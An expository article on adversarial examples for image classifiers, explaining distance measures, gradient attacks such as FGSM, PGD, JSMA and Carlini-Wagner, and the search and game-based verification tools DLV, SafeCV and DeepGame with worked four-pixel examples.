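# Game and tree search methods for finding adversarial inputs to neural networks, compared with gradient attacks

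## Adversarial examples, distances and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that a neural network misclassifies although it differs only slightly, often invisibly, from an input that the network classifies correctly. Most programs that look for such inputs are gradient attacks, which use the derivative of the network's output with respect to the input to decide which pixels to change and in which direction. From 2016, a group of researchers around Marta Kwiatkowska at Oxford and Xiaowei Huang, first at Oxford and then at Liverpool, built tools that instead search through possible sequences of small, discrete changes to an image. Two of the tools set the search up as a game in which one player picks a part of the image and the other changes pixels inside it. Search is attractive because, under certain conditions, an exhaustive search can prove that an image has no adversarial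 example within a given distance. A gradient attack cannot prove this by failing to find one.

### Classifiers and distances

A classifier takes an input, here an image written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into confidence scores exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)), which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier outputs the class with the highest confidence score.

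This example uses a grey-scale image of four pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5), and a classifier with two classes, A and B. The correct class is A. The logit of B is always 0, and the logit of A is 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 1, which is 0.4 for this image. Softmax then gives A a confidence of 0.60 and B 0.40. Both of the altered images below have a negative logit for A, so the classifier puts them in B.

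| Image | Pixels | Logit of A | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.50, 0.40, 0.60, 0.50) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change spread over all pixels | (0.44, 0.46, 0.54, 0.56) | −0.08 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Change to one pixel | (0.50, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50) | −0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last four columns give the usual measures of distance from the original. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L∞ is the largest single change. The one-pixel image is nearer to the original by L0 and L1, and the spread-out image is nearer by L2 and L∞, so it makes little sense to call an adversarial example "close" without naming the measure. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these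 measures matches human perception perfectly. L0 is also ambiguous for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three colour channels change, while others count each changed channel, so a pixel that changes in all three channels can score 1 or 3.

The network may assign an untargeted adversarial example to any wrong class, but it must assign a targeted one to a class the attacker chose beforehand, such as reading a handwritten 3 as an 8. The two are the same when there are only two classes. With ten classes, an untargeted search can use the nearest wrong class, so the shortest distance it could find is never longer than the shortest targeted distance.

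### The maximum safe radius

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) defines the maximum safe radius as the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines the same quantity as the radius of the largest ball around the input in which every point keeps the input's class. In practice the user also sets an outer limit d on the distance, and if no adversarial example lies within d, the user learns only that the radius exceeds d.

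The maximum safe radius of the four-pixel classifier can be calculated by hand. If every pixel may move by up to r, the logit of A can fall by at most 8r, because the weights' absolute values sum to 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 8. The logit has to fall by 0.4 for the class to change, so the radius in L∞ is 0.4 / 8 = 0.05. In L1, the smallest change that achieves this fall alters only the third pixel, which has the largest weight, so the radius is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.133. The radius is about 0.094 in L2 and 1 in L0.

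Suppose someone does not know these answers and has only the two altered images. The spread-out image shows that the L∞ radius is at most 0.06, which is nearly right. The one-pixel image shows that it is at most 0.20, which is true but too loose to be much use. Each is an upper bound, a distance at which an adversarial example definitely exists, though a closer one may exist too. A lower bound is a distance within which no adversarial example can exist. Proving one requires an argument that covers every input in the ball, usually infinitely many. Carlini and Wagner describe such proofs as sound but much harder to carry out in practice. Ruan and colleagues prove that the exact L0 problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance efficiently.

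A failed attack does not show that a network has no adversarial examples, and defensive distillation is the standard example. This defence trains a second network on the softened confidence scores of a first one, and it cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks and found an adversarial example for every image they tried on the defended networks. One way an attack can miss adversarial examples is by stalling where the function it follows is almost flat around the original image. For one such function, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, which is about half a million times larger. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, accordingly hold that attack techniques cannot by themselves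 certify a network.

### Four gradient attacks

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss J(θ, x, y), which is large when the network assigns low confidence to the correct label y for input x. A gradient attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input, usually to raise the loss. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel in one pass, so these derivatives take little computation.

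The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Every pixel moves by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the four-pixel example, the loss rises when the logit of A falls, so pixels 1 and 3, which have positive weights, go down and pixels 2 and 4 go up. With ε = 0.06, the result is the spread-out image in the table.

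For a linear classifier, this is the best that any L∞ change of that size can do. It shifts the logit by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, which here gives 0.06 × 2 × 4 = 0.48. Because the shift grows with n, many changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the average weight is still 2, changing each pixel by about 0.00026 is enough to shift the logit by 0.4.

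Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM on deep networks as evidence that these networks are nearly linear. A later test counts against that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the FGSM direction crosses more of these pieces than a random direction does. Yet when Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from images to the adversarial examples their own attack had found, the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold, since a line with many small kinks may still be close to straight. In either case, a single long step on a deep network extrapolates from the slope at one point, so it can fail to reach an adversarial example.

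Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the slope at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, one step of size α is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π puts the result back into the allowed region. For an L∞ limit of ε this just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point in the region and repeats the run from others. FGSM and PGD both work with a fixed budget: they look for an adversarial example within ε, and to estimate the maximum safe radius one has to run them again at smaller and smaller values of ε.

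Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, which led the team to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. They also say that the experiment does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, which would be hard for a gradient method to find but not for an exhaustive search.

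The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to change few pixels, and it is the closest of the four attacks to a tree search. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) start by computing the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class's score with respect to every pixel. Increasing a pixel's value is useful if it raises the target class's score and lowers the combined score of all the other classes. The pixel's saliency is the product of the sizes of these two effects, or zero if either has the wrong sign.

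Few single pixels pass this test, so the attack scores pairs. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Each fails alone, but their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, pass. The attack changes the best pair, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the network outputs the target class, the pixels run out, or the number of changed pixels reaches a preset cap. On a 784-pixel image, a cap of 10% allows 39 rounds. Each round can have more than 300,000 pairs to choose from. The attack picks one and never goes back to try another, so every later change builds on the first pair, even if it was a poor choice.

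Carlini and Wagner's own attack (CW) puts the distance itself into the optimisation. It looks for the change δ that minimises

D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

where D is the distance and f is a penalty that drops to zero or below exactly when the network puts the altered image in the target class. The most effective of the seven penalties they tried is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, cut off at zero. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. In the four-pixel example, with B as the target and squared L2 as the distance, f starts at 0.4. If c is below about 0.044, the cheapest compromise stops short of the boundary and the attack fails; from there upwards it arrives at the boundary, at the true minimum distance of 0.094. A deep network is less forgiving. There a large c makes the first steps chase misclassification and ignore distance, and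 the attack ends up further away than it had to. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, in their tests with 20 rounds of binary search and 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each. FGSM takes one step.

CW writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. It can restart from several random points near the image, because descent may settle in a poor local minimum. Images store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attack rounds its result. If the rounded image is no longer adversarial, the attack repairs it by changing one pixel value at a time. L0 is the number of changed pixels, which has no useful derivative, so the L0 version runs the L2 attack, finds pixels that contribute little, freezes them at their original values and repeats with the rest. The remaining set of pixels is small but not guaranteed to be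 the smallest possible.

### Access, and the four search tools

All four attacks are white-box, meaning they need the network's parameters to compute derivatives. Papernot and colleagues rank attackers by what they know, from those with the training data and the whole network down to those with only a collection of inputs and outputs. Near the bottom is the "oracle" attacker, who has black-box access and can submit any input and read the output. Kwiatkowska and Huang's group use "grey-box" for a search that also uses the network's measured sensitivity to each pixel. Ruan and colleagues measure this sensitivity as the largest drop in the current class's confidence as the pixel varies over its possible values and the others stay fixed. This takes many evaluations of the network but no derivatives, so grey-box access is closer to black-box than to white-box.

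*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presented the first of the search tools, DLV (Deep Learning Verification). DLV is white-box and was designed to search a region around an image exhaustively, working through the network layer by layer. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced the two-player game and a black-box tool, SafeCV. SafeCV explores the game with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out moves by playing random continuations. It chooses where to change the image with SIFT, an older image-processing technique that picks out distinctive points without using the network.

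Two tools followed in 2018. L0-TRE, by Ruan and colleagues, computes upper and lower bounds in the L0 measure and tightens both as it runs. DeepGame, by Wu and colleagues, extends SafeCV's game with a player who may work against the search. It also adds algorithms for lower bounds, which require a known limit on how fast the network's output can change. Huang and Kwiatkowska co-wrote all four papers, and Wu co-wrote three. In the DeepGame paper, the group timed all four of its tools against CW and JSMA, so most of the methods compared were its own.

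## Searching a region exhaustively, layer by layer: DLV

DLV searches a region around an image for points that the network puts in a different class from the image. Because the region holds infinitely many points, DLV takes a finite number of steps away from the image and checks the class at the end of each. Huang and colleagues presented it in July 2017 at Computer Aided Verification, a conference on proving that hardware and software work correctly. They guaranteed that the search would find an adversarial example if the region contained one, provided the steps met a certain condition. For a deep network, nobody has a practical way to check that a given set of steps meets that condition.

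### Regions, manipulations and ladders

A network processes an image in layers of neurons, and each layer computes its values from those of the layer before. The list of values in a layer is the image's activation there, which in the input layer is the list of pixel values. DLV can start in any layer. It takes a region around the image's activation, on the assumption that a person would put everything in the region in the same class. The network is safe for that image and region if it gives every point in the region the same class as the image.

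A manipulation changes some or all of the dimensions of an activation. In DLV, each selected dimension increases or decreases by a fixed amount, called its span, or stays the same. Each manipulation defines a box with its start and end points at opposite corners. A set of manipulations is valid at a point if their boxes together surround the point, so that the search can leave it in every direction.

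In the four-pixel classifier example, each pixel has three options and at least one pixel must change, so there are 3⁴ − 1 = 80 manipulations. With a span of 0.06, one of them produces the spread-out image from the FGSM example, which is in class B. With a span of 0.04, all 80 resulting images stay in class A.

If the region is wider than one span, DLV applies further manipulations to the results of the first, forming a chain that Huang and colleagues call a ladder. The first rung is the image's activation, each later rung is a valid manipulation of the previous one, and the ladder ends when the next step would leave the region. A set of ladders is complete if it branches into every valid manipulation at each rung, and covering if the boxes along the ladders together include the whole region. DLV then compares the classes of neighbouring rungs. If they never differ on any ladder, the region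 is a 0-variation, and the network is safe with respect to the manipulations.

The word "covering" can mislead, because the boxes cover the region but DLV evaluates the network only at the rungs, which are corners of boxes, and not inside the boxes.

### When checking the corners is enough

Two theorems connect this finite check with safety in the full sense. The first, the easy direction, is that a safe region is also safe with respect to any set of manipulations. Every rung lies in the region, so a class change between rungs shows that the region is unsafe.

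The second theorem extends the result of the finite check to the infinite region, as a verifier needs, but it holds only if the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into two smaller ones that meet at a point whose class differs from the classes at both ends. The two ends of a minimal manipulation may have different classes, because the check will detect that. Minimality excludes points of another class between two ends of the same class.

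For the four-pixel classifier, checking all the corners of a box is enough at any span. Its logit is linear, so the lowest value over the box is at a corner, and if all the corners are in A, so is the rest of the box. A deep network is nonlinear, so all the corners can be in A while a point inside the box is in B. How small the box must be to rule this out depends on the network.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is not practical, and that for a large network even deciding whether a given set is minimal is intractable. They fall back on searching in steps of one unit. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so this search cannot skip any image that such a file can hold. They call it exhaustive "albeit impractical". If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can stay the same or move one unit up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images to check, or about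 10³⁷⁴.

The second theorem no longer applies with larger steps, unless someone shows by other means that the steps are minimal. DLV can still report that a network is safe with respect to the manipulations, but that result then covers only the points it visited.

### A class change between nine points

Huang and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. They trained a small network on 5,000 sample points to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve, and it reached an accuracy of more than 99%. The network has two inputs, two outputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

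The input under test is (3.59, 1.11), and the region is the square from 2.59 to 4.59 on the first axis and from 0.11 to 2.11 on the second. With a span of 1, DLV checks nine points: the centre, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. All nine have the same class, so the network is safe with respect to these manipulations. It is not safe across the whole region, however, because the boundary between the classes runs through the square, and none of the nine points lies on the other side.

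DLV then moves to the first hidden layer. It selects two of the 20 neurons there and sets a region that extends 3.6 on either side of neuron 17's value and 3.52 on either side of neuron 19's. It lays out new steps in this region and maps the resulting points back to the plane. These points differ from the original nine, and one of them is in the other class, so DLV correctly changes its verdict to unsafe.

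The example shows that a deeper layer can expose a class change that the input grid missed, but not that going deeper was the best way to find it. In two dimensions, a finer input grid would also have worked, since a span of 0.25 needs only 81 points. The case for hidden layers rests on images, where a finer input grid has far too many points to search. Huang and colleagues appeal to a common view of deep networks, that later layers gradually turn images into a form in which a flat boundary can separate the classes. If so, a large change in such a layer ought to correspond to a more meaningful change in the image than the same number of altered pixels.

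### Refining the steps with Z3

In the starting layer, DLV ranks the neurons by how far their activations are from the layer's average and selects the most extreme ones, up to a number that the user sets. The idea is that extreme activations carry the most explicit information about the image, so changing them is more likely to change the class. Huang and colleagues also tried choosing neurons by derivatives taken across several layers, but this worked less well in their experiments. DLV is white-box because it reads and inverts the layers, but the version they tested does not follow a gradient.

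The region is a box that extends a whole number of spans on each side of the selected activations, and all other neurons keep their values. DLV searches this region for a class change. If it finds none, it declares the network safe for that layer's region and manipulations and goes on to the next layer. It stops when it finds an adversarial example or reaches the output.

Each new layer's region, when mapped back, must cover the previous layer's region, and its steps must be fine enough that a sequence of them can reproduce every step of the previous layer. By a third theorem, if the steps are this fine, safety with respect to the manipulations in the deeper layer implies the same in the shallower one. Minimal manipulations in any one layer would then be enough to prove that the original region is safe. The steps become finer from layer to layer, but Huang and colleagues say they cannot confirm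 in theory that the steps ever become minimal.

For each neuron selected in the previous layer, DLV looks at the neurons it feeds into in the new layer and selects the one with the most extreme activation. It then enlarges the new region until the first requirement holds, using Z3, a solver that decides whether a logical formula about numbers can be true. The formula for the second requirement has the form "for every point in the old region and every old step from it, there exists a sequence of new steps that arrives at the same place". DLV adjusts the spans and the permitted length of the sequence until Z3 can satisfy the formula.

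In practice, the exact version of this formula produced such small spans that the search took too much computation, so DLV uses a looser version. The sequence of new steps no longer has to arrive at the old end point. The end point only has to lie in the box of the last new step, and that step can be no longer than a tolerance ε. This tolerance was 0.1 in the two-dimensional example. For all the image networks it was 1.0, the same number as the span in the starting layer. The third theorem assumes the exact version, so on the image networks the link between layers is itself an approximation.

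DLV accepts a class change found in a hidden layer only if some image produces the changed activation. To find such an image, it works backwards one layer at a time, inverting smooth sigmoid functions directly and using Z3 for piecewise linear ones such as ReLU. Several images may produce the same activation, but the later layers compute the same output for all of them, so any one will do. DLV discards activations that no image produces. If the user has set a region in the input layer, the recovered image must also lie inside it. In the experiments on images, the search began in a hidden layer, so the limits applied to the neurons there, and the size of the change in the pixels was known only afterwards.

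### Splitting the region into features

Even a few dozen neurons have too many combinations to check, so DLV divides them into small, non-overlapping groups called features and treats each group as a unit in the search. If the features are independent of one another and contain d₁, …, dₘ neurons, one problem of size 2^(d₁+…+dₘ) becomes m separate problems of sizes 2^d₁, …, 2^dₘ.

Searching one feature at a time greatly reduces the number of points to check. Huang and colleagues used five-dimensional features for all their image networks. For MNIST, they selected up to 150 neurons, which gives 30 features. With three options for each neuron, the full region has 3¹⁵⁰ points, or about 4 × 10⁷¹, while the 30 features have 3⁵ = 243 points each, or 7,290 in total.

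The assumption that features are independent fails even for the four-pixel classifier. Let pixels 1 and 2 be one feature and pixels 3 and 4 the other, with a span of 0.06. Changes to the first feature can lower the logit of A by at most 0.18, and changes to the second by at most 0.30. Neither reaches the 0.40 needed to change the class, so each feature on its own is a 0-variation. Together they can lower the logit by 0.48, which changes the class. A search that keeps a change to the first feature while it varies the second can still find this image, but only two of the nine settings of pixels 1 and 2 lower the logit enough for the second feature to change the class. Such interactions are to be expected in a deep network, where many small changes can add up.

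DLV can move from feature to feature in two ways. Single-path search takes the features in one fixed order, starting with the most prominent. Multi-path search is meant to try every possible order, and 30 features have more than 10³² orders. DLV samples these orders with Monte Carlo tree search, which the group later made central in SafeCV. Huang and colleagues report that single-path search is enough to find adversarial examples and that multi-path search may find closer ones. Neither is exhaustive in a finite run, because single-path search follows only one order and Monte Carlo tree search is guaranteed to converge only with infinite sampling. The paper's demonstration of exhaustive search is its two-dimensional example.

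### The scale of the search

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, using networks trained on four image collections, MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, GTSRB of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and ImageNet of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The MNIST network has about 600,000 parameters, and the ImageNet network, a published one called VGG16, has 138 million. In all four networks, the value of each selected neuron could change by 1 in either direction.

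| Images | Starting layer | Neurons selected, at most | Time to find an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | First hidden layer | 150 of 21,632 (0.7%) | Up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | First hidden layer | 500 | Seconds to 20 minutes |
| GTSRB | First hidden layer | 1,000 | Seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet (VGG16) | Second layer | 20,000 of 3,211,264 (0.6%) | Not reported |

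DLV found adversarial examples for most of the MNIST images by changing no more than 100 neurons, and for some by changing fewer than 30. In one of the slower traffic-sign cases, it altered a stop sign that the network had recognised with a confidence of 1.0, and the network then classified it as a speed limit of 30 with a confidence of 0.79. On VGG16, it changed 6,346 neurons to make the network classify a street sign as a bird house. For a second street sign, it found no adversarial example within 20,000 neurons and reported the image safe.

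That second verdict is much narrower than the word suggests, because it covers only 0.6% of the neurons in one layer, moved by one unit at a time and one feature after another, while the other 3.19 million keep their values. For MNIST, the search that DLV carried through to the output layer with a verdict of "safe" was smaller still, changing at most 40 neurons in the first hidden layer.

The verdicts also depend on how many neurons the search can change. For one CIFAR-10 image, Huang and colleagues raised this limit in steps of 20. The network was safe at each smaller limit and unsafe at 145, where it classified the image as a truck. Single-path search found adversarial examples for 52.3% of 500 MNIST images when it could change 75 neurons, 79% with 150 and 98% with 450. For nearly half of the images, then, the search failed at 75 neurons because of the limit, so the failure is weak evidence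 that the network is safe.

A "safe" verdict in a hidden layer also gives no lower bound on the maximum safe radius around the image in L0, L1, L2 or L∞. The 21,632 neurons of the MNIST layer are 32 filters, each applied at 26 × 26 positions, and each filter covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. A pixel away from the edge therefore feeds 9 × 32 = 288 neurons. Changing that pixel generally changes all 288, which takes the image out of a region where only 40 or 150 neurons may change. DLV can thus declare an MNIST image safe without ruling out an adversarial example that differs from it in a single pixel.

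### How later surveys classify DLV

Two surveys of neural network verification disagree about which guarantee DLV lacks. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It calls a verifier complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. According to this survey, the original DLV is always complete by these definitions but sound only if its search tree is minimal.

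*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses much the same definitions but reaches a different conclusion, that replacing a region with discrete points does not guarantee completeness and that soundness is also hard to guarantee. It argues that violations can be missed when the points are too sparse to capture the shape of the network's output. Under the survey's own definitions, however, a missed violation is a failure of soundness. Completeness fails when a verifier raises false alarms, and DLV has little trouble with those because it confirms a class change by producing an image that the network misclassifies. The classification by Liu and colleagues therefore fits DLV better. The surveys agree that DLV can call a region safe when it is not. Many researchers call a verifier complete only if, given enough time, it either proves a region free of adversarial examples or returns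 one, and DLV does not meet this definition without minimal steps.

Liu and colleagues also wrote a simplified version of DLV. Before searching, it calculates a range that is certain to contain every output the region can produce. It answers "holds" only if the whole range is acceptable. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample, and reports a violation even if it finds none. This version is sound but not complete, and its search can only prove a region unsafe.

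Opinions also differ on how well DLV scales. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* concludes that the approach does not scale to larger networks, because the number of points explodes. In their own 2018 survey, Huang and colleagues write that it scales to networks such as VGG16, though with high complexity. Both views are defensible, since DLV runs on VGG16 but searches only a small part of one layer. Reluplex, a solver-based verifier from 2017, instead encodes the whole network and leaves no gaps between points. It was demonstrated on networks of up to 300 ReLU neurons, whereas the MNIST network that DLV searched has 630,016. According to the original DLV paper, verification takes time exponential in the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

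In their 2018 survey, Huang and colleagues list DLV among methods that compute converging upper and lower bounds, separately from those with deterministic guarantees. They also point out that DLV lacked the Lipschitz constant that lets SafeCV and DeepGame guarantee that manipulations are minimal. This constant limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

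## The two-player game over features and pixels

SafeCV and DeepGame search over pixels instead of hidden layers, and they define a feature as a part of the image. Player I picks a feature and Player II changes pixels inside it, while the network stays fixed. In the version that Wicker and colleagues tested, the players cooperate, so the game is an ordinary minimisation. Wu and colleagues added a competitive version, in which Player I works against Player II by trying to keep adversarial examples far from the original image.

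### The rules and the rewards

A state of the game consists of the current image and, on Player II's turn, the feature that Player I has just picked. Play starts from the original image. Player I picks a feature, which leaves the image unchanged. Player II then picks pixels within that feature and raises or lowers them by a fixed step τ, and the turn passes back to Player I. Play ends when the network assigns the image to the target class (or to any wrong class, in an untargeted search) or when the image's distance from the original exceeds the budget d.

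SafeCV and DeepGame define a move differently. SafeCV's rules let Player II move a set of pixels in the same direction, but in their experiments Wicker and colleagues changed only one pixel per move, setting all its colour channels to 0 or 1 instead of moving them by τ. In DeepGame, a move changes one colour channel of one pixel by τ.

Under the rules as written, a play can go on forever, although both papers state that every play must end. Player II can keep raising and lowering the same pixel without leaving the budget. This does no harm when the players cooperate, since neither gains by stalling, but in a competitive game Player II could stall to avoid losing. The examples below therefore forbid moves that undo earlier ones.

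SafeCV's reward is 1/D, where D is the distance between the final image and the original, and Player I tries to maximise it. DeepGame's reward is D itself, which Player II tries to minimise. The reward of an earlier state is the average of the rewards that can follow, weighted by the probability of each choice. Plays that run out of budget also receive a reward, but it is always worse than the reward for any adversarial example within d.

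The reward formulas of DeepGame and SafeCV rank plays in the same order when no choices are random. With random choices, the rankings can differ because SafeCV's inverse distance gives great weight to an occasional very close adversarial example. Suppose one feature leads to a distance D of 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, and another always leads to 0.3. The average distance is 0.5 for the first feature, so the second scores higher under DeepGame's reward. The average of 1/D is about 5.6 for the first and 3.3 for the second, so the first scores higher under SafeCV's reward.

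### A play on four pixels

The four-pixel image from the opening section, (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5), has a class A logit of 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 1 = 0.4. In this example, pixels 1 and 2 form feature F, and pixels 3 and 4 form feature G. Each step changes one pixel by 0.1, and the changed image must stay within an L2 distance of 0.3 from the original. One step in the harmful direction lowers the logit by 0.2 for pixel 1, 0.1 for pixel 2, 0.3 for pixel 3 and 0.2 for pixel 4.

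In this play, Player I picks F every time:

| Turn | Player I | Player II | Image | Logit of A | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | Lowers pixel 1 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| 2 | F | Raises pixel 2 | (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.141 |
| 3 | F | Lowers pixel 1 | (0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.224 |

The image is now in class B, so play ends with a reward of 0.224 in DeepGame and 1/0.224, or about 4.5, in SafeCV. If Player I had picked G on the second turn, Player II could have lowered pixel 3 and ended the game on that turn at a distance of 0.141. No play can end at a smaller distance, because a single step lowers the logit by at most 0.3, too little to change the image's class, and any two steps move the image at least 0.141. The true maximum safe radius, 0.094, is smaller because a step of 0.1 is too coarse to reach the nearest adversarial example.

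Player II can also play badly. If it raises pixel 1 four times, the image is at a distance of 0.4 and still in class A. Play ends because the budget has run out, and DeepGame's reward is 0.4.

### Where the features come from

SafeCV builds its features from SIFT, which blurs the image by increasing amounts and looks for points that are lighter or darker than all their neighbours, both in the image and at neighbouring levels of blur. SIFT then halves the resolution and repeats. The points it finds, called keypoints, tend to remain detectable when the image shifts, rotates or changes size. SafeCV uses each keypoint's position, size and response strength, which reflects how persistently the point appears across levels of blur.

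Keypoints alone would leave out most of the pixels, so SafeCV centres a two-dimensional bell curve, or Gaussian, on each one. The keypoint's size is the standard deviation of the curve, and its share of the total response strength is the weight. With two keypoints of strengths 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If a keypoint has a size of 4 pixels, a pixel 4 columns from its centre is 0.61 times as likely to come up as the central one, and a pixel 12 columns away only about 0.01 times. Together the curves form a Gaussian mixture, a map of probabilities over the whole image. (The formula in the paper multiplies the weighted curves, presumably by mistake, since a mixture adds them and a product of bell curves has a single peak.)

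This map favours spots that stand out from their surroundings and gives little probability to plain background. Wicker and colleagues defend the choice by noting that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even though earlier work had found the gradient directions of different networks to be orthogonal. They infer that such examples may depend more on the image than on any one network's gradient. However, Min Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), reports that some well-trained networks gave more importance to background pixels than to the main object, and SIFT would steer a search away from those pixels. Wicker and colleagues' search adjusts the weights of the keypoints as it learns how the network responds, and they do not assume that SIFT and the network pick out the same features.

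DeepGame needs each pixel to belong to exactly one feature. Its grey-box method ranks the pixels by how sensitive the network is to them and splits the ranking into groups, whose pixels need not be adjacent. Wu and colleagues split a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship into ten groups this way, and the most sensitive groups resembled the ship's silhouette. In the four-pixel classifier, the network is most sensitive to pixel 3, equally sensitive to pixels 1 and 4, and least sensitive to pixel 2, so F and G are one possible grouping. The method varies one pixel at a time, so it gives a low rank to pixels that matter only in combination with others.

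DeepGame can also derive its features from SIFT or from superpixels, which are clusters of pixels with similar colours. Superpixels can be computed without running the network and tend to follow regions a person could name, such as a patch of sky, but their boundaries may not match anything the network responds to. For video, Wu uses optical flow, the apparent movement between frames. Player I picks a flow and Player II modifies it.

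When the players cooperate, none of these methods rules out an adversarial example, because every pixel belongs to some feature or has a nonzero probability in SafeCV's mixture. The choice of method affects only how soon the search finds a good one. When the players compete, the choice of features can change who wins. If pixel 2 of the four-pixel image forms one feature and the other three pixels form another, Player I can pick pixel 2 every time. That pixel would have to rise by more than 0.4 to change the class, which is over the budget, so Player I wins. With the same network and image but features F and G, Player II can always reach an adversarial example at 0.224.

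### When the players cooperate

SafeCV and DeepGame differ in which player's role can change. In SafeCV, Player I always looks for an adversarial input a short distance from the original, while Player II can help, oppose or choose at random. In DeepGame, Player II always has that goal, and Player I can help or oppose.

| Version | Player I (feature) | Player II (pixels) | Result of best play |
|---|---|---|---|
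| SafeCV, cooperator | Shortens the distance | Shortens the distance | Nearest reachable adversarial example |
| SafeCV, adversary | Shortens the distance | Lengthens the distance | Upper end of the severity interval |
| SafeCV, nature | Shortens the distance | Chooses at random | A value in between |
| DeepGame, cooperative | Shortens the distance | Shortens the distance | Nearest reachable adversarial example |
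| DeepGame, competitive | Lengthens the distance | Shortens the distance | Feature robustness |

In the cooperative versions, Player I chooses features and Player II chooses pixels within them, both to minimise the same value, so their best joint play gives the smallest value overall. Wicker et al. and Wu et al. prove that each image on the grid of steps can be reached by some play, so the best play finds the nearest adversarial example on that grid. A single player choosing pixels directly would find the same example. Both papers note that this game is not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is not the other's loss.

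The usual solution concept in game theory, the Nash equilibrium, would be less useful here because it can miss the best adversarial example. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In the four-pixel game, suppose that Player I always picks F, and that Player II plays well in F but would make only harmless changes in G. Player I gains nothing by switching to G, and Player II cannot beat 0.224 while Player I stays with F. This is an equilibrium, but it misses the adversarial example at 0.141. The tools therefore optimise the two players' choices jointly.

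Splitting each move into two choices helps organise the search. An MNIST digit has 1,568 possible moves, since each pixel can go up or down. With ten features of equal size, the search picks one of the ten and then one of about 157 moves within it, so it can find promising features before it has tried most of their pixels. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the game has about 1,000²⁰ states for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet photographs. These are too many to search exhaustively, so both tools sample the game with Monte Carlo tree search.

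SafeCV's other two versions are meant to show how much the result depends on Player II. Wicker and colleagues call the distance to an adversarial example its severity. Their severity interval runs from the distance found with a cooperative Player II to the distance found with an adversarial one, and they state that a random Player II gives a distance in between. This order holds for perfect play, but if the searches stop early, any of the three distances can be the largest or smallest.

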